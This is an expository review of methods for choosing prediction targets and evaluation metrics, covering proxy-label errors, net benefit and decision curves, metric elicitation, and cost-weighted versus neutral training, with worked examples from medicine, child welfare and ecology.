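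To see why the steps after a prediction matter, suppose an alarm correctly identifies 100 patients a month. Staff already know about 70 of them and act on 10 of the other 30. If a better model identifies 120 patients and these proportions stay the same, staff will act on 12 they didn't already know about. If the hospital instead keeps the original model but agrees what to do after an alert, and staff follow the plan every time, they will act on all 30.

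Drawing the chain may also show that prediction isn't the main problem. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations often use models to ration a scarce service when expanding it might serve the goal better. But they present the diagram as an illustration and offer no evidence that teams who draw one choose better targets.

### A checklist for proxy labels

A logic diagram starts from the prediction, so it can miss faults in the labels. Guerdan and colleagues' *Ground(less) Truth* lists five ways a proxy can differ from the intended outcome. The table applies them to a child abuse hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate and a model uses later placement in foster care as its proxy for harm.

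| Source of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The proxy differs from the intended outcome | Some children come to harm but never enter foster care |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Support kept a child safe, so the family looks low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome can appear only after certain decisions | A child enters care only if workers investigate |
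| Selection bias | Past decisions left some kinds of people over- or under-represented in the labels | Workers investigated more reports from one district |
| Confounding | Unrecorded information affected both the decision and the outcome | A worker heard fear in the caller's voice |

A team using the list first asks whether the decision can affect the outcome. If it can't, Guerdan and colleagues treat measurement error as the only one of the five that applies. This shortcut can miss other problems in some environmental tasks. An official's decision doesn't change the carbon in a forest overnight, but clustered field plots can still make a carbon map look more accurate than it is. The researchers do acknowledge that selection bias can arise wherever people collect data non-randomly.

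The team then writes down its measurement model, the rule that turns recorded information into an estimate of Y*. Every predictive model has one. A team that simply trains on foster care placements has adopted the rule Y* = Y, perhaps without noticing. Held-out data can't test this rule directly, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest several indirect checks. For example, a team can train a model on one proxy and test it on others, such as hospital admissions or repeat reports to the hotline.

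Another method is sensitivity analysis, which means calculating how wrong the proxy would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a patient's risk of diabetes is 1.2% when estimated from doctors' diagnoses, and a blood test is worthwhile above 1.5%. If doctors miss a share m of cases at random, the true risk is 1.2% / (1 − m), so the patient should have the test if doctors miss more than 20% of cases. The team then needs to find out whether doctors miss that many.

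Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed 72 laboratory studies of people making decisions with the help of predictive models. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the proxy was the same as the intended outcome, that the people and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. The checklist covers these neglected problems, but the review doesn't address whether it helps a team find them.

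### Measuring the outcome directly on a sample

To find out how many cases doctors miss, a team has to measure diabetes in a way that doesn't depend on who visits a doctor. It rarely needs to do this for everyone:

1. Draw a random sample from the population that the model will cover.
2. Measure everyone in the sample in the same way, whatever their records contain.
3. Compare the measurements with the recorded labels, separately for each important group.
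4. Use the results to test the model, correct its predictions or build a better label.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had such measurements because the health survey they used to check doctors' diagnoses included blood tests. They counted people as having diabetes if either a blood test or a doctor's diagnosis indicated it, presumably because treatment can return a patient's blood sugar to normal. Their result is the most convincing evidence for any of these methods because the blood tests revealed an underestimate of risk that the diagnoses alone would have missed.

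A fairly small sample can be enough to show a problem. About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, so a random sample of 1,000 should include about 100 cases. If doctors had diagnosed 75 of them, the team would estimate that doctors miss 25% of cases, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 34%. The patient with a recorded risk of 1.2% would then have a true risk of about 1.4% to 1.8%, and would probably benefit from screening.

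A group that made up a tenth of the same sample would contribute about ten cases, too few to tell whether doctors miss 10% or 50% of them. A team that suspects error rates differ between groups should therefore sample more people from smaller groups. It should also consider who turns up, since people who rarely see a doctor may also ignore an invitation to a blood test.

Direct measurement works only if there is a known way to measure the intended outcome, and no test exists for harm caused by a crowded emergency department. For outcomes that depend on what would have happened under different conditions, the closest equivalent to direct measurement is a randomised trial.

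### Software for comparing targets

A team with several plausible targets may want to try them all, but preparing medical records for each one can take a lot of code. Sivaraman and colleagues built a program called Tempo to make this quicker and to let clinicians see what the data scientists are doing. A data scientist defines the population, inputs, target and timing in short queries, such as one that counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit. Changing the prediction horizon from 30 days to 90 takes a small edit. Tempo then trains a model and shows which kinds of patients the model flags.

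Tempo also warns users when a prediction may be trivial. It trains a second model on only the five most important inputs and raises an alert if this model reaches at least 95% of the full model's performance. A doctor who already knows those five inputs may learn little from the prediction, though the alert doesn't prove that the target is bad.

The developers tried Tempo with three teams. One wanted to predict which patients receiving health care at home would return to hospital within 30 days. Its first model, built on data from 7,537 patients, had an AUC of only 0.585. According to the alert, a history of heart failure, kidney disease and cancer was enough to make the prediction. A pharmacy expert found this completely unsurprising and wanted to know about preventable causes, such as patients not taking their medicines. The team therefore looked for causes within a single disease, starting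 with the 1,849 patients who had kidney disease, but the AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

The team never found a workable target during the study, but it learned this before spending months on a finished model. In another case, an expert in medical data saw that a model predicting who would need a blood-pressure drug for sepsis was mostly picking out patients who had already received it. The expert then rebuilt the model, excluding anyone who had taken the drug in the past eight hours. Tempo can reveal faults like these. But its developers ran the case studies themselves and had no comparison teams, so we can't tell how much sooner the experts noticed the faults than they would have without it.

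*A User-based Visual Analytics Workflow for Exploratory Model Analysis* (Cashman, Humayoun and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that starts from the dataset instead of the goal. The software lists prediction problems the dataset allows, and the user picks one. An automated system then trains several models for that problem. The user compares their predictions on held-out data, then exports the best model or goes back to try another problem. Nine data modellers tested a prototype and were able to build models and choose between them.

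Exploratory Model Analysis is a fast way to find out what is predictable. But because its stated aims include discovering variables that support reliable predictions, a user could end up with a model that accurately predicts something nobody needs to know. In the 48-person experiment on choosing targets, people who saw only accuracy scores tended to pick less relevant targets.

### Scoring relevance by machine

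One remedy is to put a relevance score next to the accuracy score. Guo and colleagues calculated theirs with a sentence-embedding model, a language model that converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. If u is the vector for a description of the intended outcome and v is the vector for a candidate target, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

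relevance = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Students and the program judged which of two candidate targets was more relevant. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Mental health targets | Academic targets |
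|---|---|---|
| Program and four student judges | 0.442 | 0.643 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.454 | 0.491 |
| Program and participants in the main experiment | 0.425 | 0.528 |

If chance agreement is 50%, kappas of 0.442 and 0.643 mean that the program and a judge chose the same target for about 72% and 82% of the pairs. The student judges agreed with one another on about 73% and 75% of the pairs.

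A score like this can flag an obviously irrelevant target, but is less likely to flag a bad one that seems plausible. Guo and colleagues warn that such models mainly detect overlaps in language and category, and can miss causal relationships. For example, "cost of medical care" and "need for medical care" are similar phrases, but you can't tell from the wording that Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill White patients.

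### AI systems that propose the task

Some newer systems use a language model to set up some or all of the prediction task. *Large Language Models for Automated Cross-Domain Machine Learning Task Type Identification* (2026) describes one that identifies a dataset's subject and the type of machine-learning task. The user still has to name the target, which according to the paper "cannot easily be inferred automatically". Tempo now has an AI assistant that turns a plain request into a query that a clinician can check. According to *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), this covers only data extraction, and how to make predictive modelling equally easy to check remains an open question.

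Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models notice that past decisions have affected the outcomes in a dataset. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictions in child welfare, health care and employment. In each case, the intended outcome was what would happen to people without an intervention, such as extra care. If T = 0 means that someone did not receive the intervention, a simple solution is to train only on those people:

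E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that past decisions did not depend on relevant information missing from X. The second step holds because Y(0) is the recorded outcome for people who did not receive the intervention. For the invented pneumonia patients, this would mean training only on those who stayed at home, which would raise the predicted risk for patients with asthma from 7.5% to 30%.

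Without any guidance, the models often used unsuitable methods:

| Share of responses with a suitable method | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models tested in September 2026 | 23% | 2% | 78% |

When Zhang and Coston specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of responses were suitable. The newer models also nearly always did well when given a simple description of the intervention and how people would use the predictions. They could evidently write the right code, but often didn't when given only a bare request.

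Some of these failures reflect an ambiguous request. In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affected outcomes, but the code did not account for this. One response from GPT-6 Astra described its predictions as risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. The description was accurate, but the model was wrong for this purpose, and a user who read only the code or the test score would miss the problem. Zhang and Coston chose this fault because it has a definite fix, so their results don't show whether a model would detect that cost is a poor proxy for need.

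People may not correct an AI system's choice of target. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. An analyst who writes down the intended outcome before consulting the agent could compare the agent's suggestion with it.

### Deciding not to build a predictor

Any of these methods may lead a team to conclude that it has no target worth predicting. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose that teams consider this possibility from the start by answering questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suitable, and that they record their answers. A record would make it harder to forget an early objection once the team has an accurate model.

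*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a more general case about systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. According to Zhang and Coston's summary, the paper identifies recurring harms and limitations of these systems and argues that developers should have to justify using them. This would reverse the common presumption that developers need only show that a model is accurate, leaving critics to find the harm. If similar faults keep appearing in courts, hospitals and schools, a new system's accuracy is weak evidence that it will help.

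One reply is that an organisation without a model still has to choose people somehow. Liu and colleagues call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from Johnson and Zhang, who studied how US agencies decide who gets housing vouchers. The agencies' priority categories mixed ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs, and did not aim at any stated housing outcome. Such categories are proxies too, and nobody may ever have checked them. Rejecting a model therefore doesn't free the agency from the problem of choosing a target. (All four critics are also among the many authors of Liu and colleagues' working paper, so the two positions may not be far apart.)

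The evidence from systems in use is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths, but also an earlier version of the Epic model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk scores, but warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

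The reply justifies comparing a model with the current rules, but the developer must still show that the model does better. An agency should also consider other uses of the money for the model. For example, a more accurate ranking of 1,000 applicants for 100 housing vouchers still leaves 900 people without one, so the agency should work out how many more vouchers that money could buy.

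## Methods for choosing evaluation metrics

A team that has found a good target can still pick the wrong model if its metric ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences and found that most of the common metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Mean squared error gives the same penalty for predicting ten patients too many as for ten too few.

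### Net benefit

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have cancer, and two models pick people for a biopsy. Model A finds 80 of the 100 but also flags 200 healthy people. Model B finds 60 and flags 50 healthy people. Model A classifies 78% of the group correctly and Model B 91%, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 90% correctly.

Choosing between them requires knowing how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. Doctors can express this as a threshold, p, the lowest risk at which a biopsy is worthwhile. For a patient whose risk is exactly p, the expected good and the expected harm are equal:

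p × benefit to a person with cancer = (1 − p) × harm to a healthy person

The harm of one unnecessary biopsy is therefore p/(1 − p) times the benefit of finding one cancer. At a threshold of 10% this ratio is 1/9, so the doctor would accept up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Net benefit uses the ratio to subtract false positives from true positives in a group of n people:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p/(1 − p)

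In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare net benefit to a wine importer's profit. The importer earns dollars and spends euros, and needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other. In net benefit, the exchange rate is p/(1 − p), where p is the threshold probability. A net benefit of 0.058 is as good as finding 58 cancers per 1,000 people with no unnecessary biopsies.

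| | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.030 | −0.006 |
| Model B | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Biopsy for everyone | 0.082 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.286 |
| Biopsy for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is better than model B at a threshold of 10% and worse at 20%. It finds 20 more cancers but leads to 150 more unnecessary biopsies, or 7.5 for each extra cancer, so it is the better model for doctors whose threshold is below about 12%. At a threshold of 2%, offering everyone a biopsy is better than using either model. At 30%, using A is worse than offering no biopsies.

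A decision curve plots these numbers across a range of thresholds. Models A and B give only a yes or a no, but a model that gives probabilities flags different people at each threshold, so its counts also change along the curve. When doctors already biopsy everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the result as biopsies avoided. At a threshold of 10%, using model A instead of biopsying everyone is equivalent to avoiding 52 unnecessary biopsies per 100 people without missing any cancers.

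Net benefit also penalises poor calibration, which AUC does not measure. If a programmer accidentally divided every predicted risk by ten, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change. But a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4%, and would probably decline the biopsy.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends on medicine and on what patients want, so a team can't calculate it from the model's results. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is a threshold of 10%, but clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon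 who uses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, the disagreement doesn't matter. If the curves cross, somebody has to narrow the range or let different users choose different models. A score that averages over thresholds can hide the crossing. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that it amounts to a weighted average of rescaled net benefit over every possible ratio of costs, including ratios that no doctor would accept. The paper suggests averaging over only the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

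The choice of threshold also rests on an assumption about how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worthwhile for patients with a risk above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. A single threshold is a poor guide when the drug works much better for some patients than for others with the same risk. Vickers and colleagues point to another version of the method for models that predict the benefit of treatment.

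Net benefit is calculated from the labels as given, so a hospital that uses cost as a proxy for illness would count an expensive but fairly healthy patient as a true positive. It also leaves out the burden of using the model. If an input requires a painful or risky test, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the model were perfect. If the answer is 50, the team subtracts 1/50, or 0.02, from the net benefit. If only model A needed the test, this subtraction would make model B better than model A at a threshold of 10%.

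### Structured guides

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for evaluating medical models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. They asked whether each measure is proper, meaning that no model is expected to score better than the true probabilities, and whether it clearly measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions. Seventeen measures passed both tests, fourteen passed one, and only F1 failed both.

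F1 is a popular way to combine precision and recall. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is 0.42 for model A and 0.57 for model B. F1 doesn't account for how many unnecessary biopsies a doctor would accept to find a cancer, so it would favour B whether that number was two or fifty. Van Calster and colleagues recommend instead reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease.

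*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) is a similar guide for medical image analysis. A team first records a "fingerprint" of its problem, which covers what the clinicians care about and features of the data, such as the size of the objects in the images. The team then uses the guide to find suitable metrics and learn their pitfalls. Object size matters because many teams score an outline by how much it overlaps with an expert's, and the same error lowers that score more for a small object. Missing one pixel of a 4-pixel lesion lowers the Dice score, a common measure of overlap, from 1 to 0.86, while missing one pixel of a 400-pixel lesion lowers it to 0.999. A clinic that needs to find every small lesion would do better to count how many the model detects.

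A guide like this can stop a team from copying an unsuitable metric out of habit. But the team still has to learn from the clinicians what they care about, and the clinicians may not be able to express that in numbers.

### Metric elicitation

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed asking experts the easier question of which of two classifiers has better results. An algorithm then uses a series of these answers to work out how bad each type of error is relative to the others.

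In the simplest case, the algorithm assumes that the expert judges classifiers by the score:

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

Here TN and TP are the shares of all patients whom the classifier correctly clears and correctly flags, and only the weight a is unknown. The best classifier by this score flags everyone whose risk is at least a. The weight is therefore the same number as the threshold p in net benefit, and the algorithm can find it by finding the threshold whose results the expert likes best:

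1. Take five evenly spaced thresholds across the possible range, starting with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Show the expert the results for each neighbouring pair, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain the expert's favourite.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and take its midpoint.

An expert whose ideal threshold is 0.14 would prefer 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1, so the range narrows to between 0 and 0.5. Narrowing it to a width of 0.05 or less takes five rounds of four questions each, or 20 questions. A width of 0.01 takes two more rounds, or 28 questions in total. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm in their setting can make the number of questions grow more slowly as precision increases.

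The method makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the expert cares only about the numbers of correct and incorrect results, and that every missed cancer counts the same, whether the patient is 30 or 90. The model's probabilities must be roughly right, since the algorithm uses them to build the classifiers it compares. The expert's answers can be wrong only when the two classifiers are almost equally good.

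Hiranandani and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated experts with known weights, and it recovered the weights almost exactly. They also extended it to metrics that are ratios, such as F1, but the results were less clear. In one test on real data, the true weights on true positives and true negatives in the numerator were 0.8 and 0.2, and the algorithm returned 0.23 and 0.77. The recovered metric still gave the test's classifiers scores roughly proportional to those from the true metric. A metric like this might choose good models, even though its weights may not describe what the expert values.

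*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test of metric elicitation with people. Ten participants compared charts showing how many of 100 patients each classifier correctly or wrongly diagnosed with breast cancer. After the algorithm had estimated a participant's metric weight, the participant answered 15 more questions about randomly chosen pairs of charts. The estimated metrics predicted 91% of these answers on average, ranging from 73% to 100% across participants.

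The weights differed widely, making a missed cancer anywhere from less than twice to about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. All ten participants knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which is a good argument for asking them to compare results instead. The high agreement is harder to interpret because some pairs may have contained an obviously better classifier, in which case quite different weights might have predicted most of the same answers. The study had no baseline to rule this out. Half the participants reported no knowledge of health care, and some said a description of how each error would affect patients would have helped.

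Later work covers more kinds of preference. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds considerations beyond accuracy to the metric. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) deals with classifiers that can return several possible labels when the correct one is uncertain. It shows users a small set of individual cases to compare.

### Learning a metric from ecologists

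Some ecological models predict how much carbon dioxide a field will absorb or release on each day of a year. A table of errors is not enough to judge such a model, so ecologists often compare the predicted curve with the measured one by eye. They might prefer a model that gets the summer peak right to one with a smaller average error. *LLM-based Evaluation Policy Extraction for Ecological Modeling* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called APEF that tries to turn these judgements into a written scoring rule.

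In APEF, experts look at pairs of predicted curves and say which is closer to the measurements. APEF starts with a formula that compares the curves' peak timing, peak height, slope and curvature. A language model adjusts the formula's weights to match the experts' choices. It also uses the record of those adjustments to write a readable policy with named measures, a formula for each, points that add up to ten, and a rule for ties. One policy gave 4 points to correlation with the measured curve and 1.5 points to each of four other measures, including the timing of the peak period. The language model can add or remove only one measure at a time, and APEF keeps a new policy only if it does better on separate validation data in at least 70% of repeated runs.

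For the main test, Cheng and colleagues made 20 imitation predictions by distorting one year of measurements from an American cropland site. Three experts compared the predictions in pairs, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The table shows how closely several methods matched the resulting ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. "Plant growth" here means gross primary production, the carbon plants absorb through photosynthesis. PRP-Rank uses a language model to compare the predictions directly, without learning from the experts.

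| Method | Carbon dioxide | Plant growth | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| PRP-Rank | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| APEF | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

APEF did best in all three columns, but the evidence is weak because it learned from ten curves and was tested on only five. In a single test of that size, a random ranking has about a 12% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.7 or more. Much of APEF's advantage over R² for carbon dioxide may also come simply from using a language model, since PRP-Rank, which also uses one, did almost as well.

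Another test measured how well APEF could reproduce the rankings that ILAMB, an established scoring system for land models, gave to predictions from seven real climate models. APEF scored 0.75 for carbon dioxide and 0.82 for plant growth. TILDE-Q, an existing measure of differences in shape, scored 0.86 for both, and most ordinary error metrics scored above 0.85. ILAMB combines such metrics, so there was little beyond them for APEF to find.

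APEF learns the preferences of whoever does the judging. Cheng and colleagues note that agronomists care most about the growing season, while climatologists care about how much carbon crops absorb over a year or how this varies between years. A policy learned from one group could mislead the other. Even the three experts in the study agreed only moderately about carbon dioxide, with a kappa of 0.58, and because their judgments were combined by vote, the final ranking doesn't show where they disagreed. Since the policy is written out, a climatologist can at least see that an agronomist's rule gives most of its points to the summer.

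An expert's judgment of a model's output is also only a proxy for whether the model helps. When a team can calculate the quantity it needs from that output, such as the number of chimpanzees in a park, it should compare that quantity directly.

### Training a model on the decision

A team that can score a model by the decisions it leads to could also use that score as the training loss. Researchers call this decision-focused learning. For example, the allocation score for epidemic forecasts measures the shortages that result from following a forecast. A team using decision-focused learning would train the model to reduce those shortages instead of its forecast errors.

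Suppose a health service can send one mobile clinic to either of two villages. Ten people are ill in the first village and twelve in the second. One model predicts 10 and 9, so the service sends the clinic to the first village and reaches two fewer people than it could have. Another model predicts 20 and 25. Its errors are much larger, but the service using it would choose the right village. The first model therefore scores better on squared error but worse on a decision-focused loss.

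Training this way is difficult because decisions change in jumps, as the share of wrong answers does. If the first model raised its prediction for the second village from 9 to 9.5, the clinic would still go to the wrong place and the loss would stay the same. Developers therefore train with a smoother loss that approximates the true one.

The second model would also work badly for other decisions, such as how much medicine to pack. A model that suits one decision may need retraining when the decision changes, whereas a good forecast of each village's cases would work for both decisions.

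*Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for taking the decision into account. People combine a model's predictions with their own checks and other sources of information, so the value of a prediction depends on what else they know. Training a model to maximise overall accuracy is therefore generally not best. For example, if doctors always recognise severe pneumonia, a hospital gains little from a model that improves only on severe cases.

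### When cost-weighted training backfires

A simpler and more common way to account for the harm from each error is to multiply the training penalty for the worse one. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer can give each X-ray with pneumonia 99 times the weight. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can produce a worse model, even when models are judged by the weighted loss.

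Their alternative is to train without weights and adjust the probabilities afterwards. If the neutral model gives a probability of q, the best prediction under the weighted loss is:

adjusted probability = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This turns a probability of 1% into 50%, 10% into 92%, and 50% into 99%.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a model learns about an X-ray from what it reports. Weighting gives the right incentive for reporting, because reporting the inflated probability minimizes the weighted loss, but it weakens the incentive to learn. The best report is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These reports are so close that learning to distinguish the two X-rays hardly reduces the loss, and since training works by reducing the loss, it does little to teach the model that distinction. If only pneumonia cases counted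 toward the loss, the model could minimize it by reporting 100% for every X-ray, without learning anything.

A doctor who weighs errors this way would act on any risk above 1%, so telling a 10% risk from a 50% risk wouldn't change the decision. If training were perfect, a network could ignore that difference without making decisions worse. Learning the difference might also help a network recognise risks near 1%, but the experiments don't test this.

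The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of a set of 91,324 chest X-rays, and another kind of network on two sets of everyday photographs. In each experiment, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and trained each version five times. The table shows averages on test images. Lower losses are better, as are higher decision scores, which measure the value of the final classifications.

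| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, neutral training then adjustment | Decision score, weighted | Decision score, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
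| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training gave a lower loss every time. For every class except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The adjustment was needed, because without it the neutral pneumonia model did worse than the weighted one.

The effect on decisions was much smaller. For two of the four chest conditions, the average decision score didn't change. An earlier study by three of the same researchers, limited to whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, found a real but practically small difference. The problem may therefore be worse when a model has to distinguish many classes. A ratio of 99 to 1 is also extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that weighting could help in some tasks because it strengthens the incentive to distinguish between very low probabilities.

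The cause is also less certain than the result, because ordinary noise could explain part of the difference. Only about 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 X-rays, showed pneumonia, so heavy weighting made the model depend on very few examples. Autor and colleagues reply that if noise were the only cause, neutral training would do better even without the adjustment. That doesn't rule out noise, because the unadjusted predictions estimate the plain probability and would do badly on a weighted loss in any case.

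In a 2022 comparison cited by Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that including costs somewhere in the decision process matters more than whether that happens during training or afterwards.

### Where the costs belong

For a classifier that gives probabilities, the decision threshold is usually the best place to account for how harmful each kind of error is. The developer can train the model on a neutral, proper loss and check its calibration. A hospital that acts at a predicted risk of 5% and one that acts at 20% can then share the model, and either can change its threshold without retraining. This fails if the probabilities are badly wrong. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a risk of 40%, a hospital that sets its threshold at 10% isn't acting at the level of risk it intended.

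The training loss should include the costs of prediction errors when nobody can account for them later. If an ordering system can store only one number for next week's supplies, and each missing unit costs ten times as much as buying one, the model should train on a loss whose best prediction is the 90% quantile. A forecast of the mean isn't enough to calculate that quantile. Decision-focused training may also be worthwhile when a model is too simple to predict everything well and will serve only one decision.

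In either case, the natural comparison is a neutral model with an adjustment. The Mayo Clinic team tripled the weight on crowded hours and caught far more of them. Under the same formula, with 3 in place of 99, a weighted model with an alarm threshold of 50% corresponds to a neutral model with a threshold of 25%. Testing both on the same held-out hours would show whether the weighting improved the model or just made the alarm more sensitive.

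Some drawbacks, such as the burden of an invasive test or the expense of running a slow model, should count only when people evaluate the finished models, because changing the threshold can't reduce them. The harm of each error should also wait until then if users disagree about it and the developer has no authority to settle the question. For example, a decision curve covering thresholds from 5% to 40% lets each surgeon see which model is better at their own threshold.
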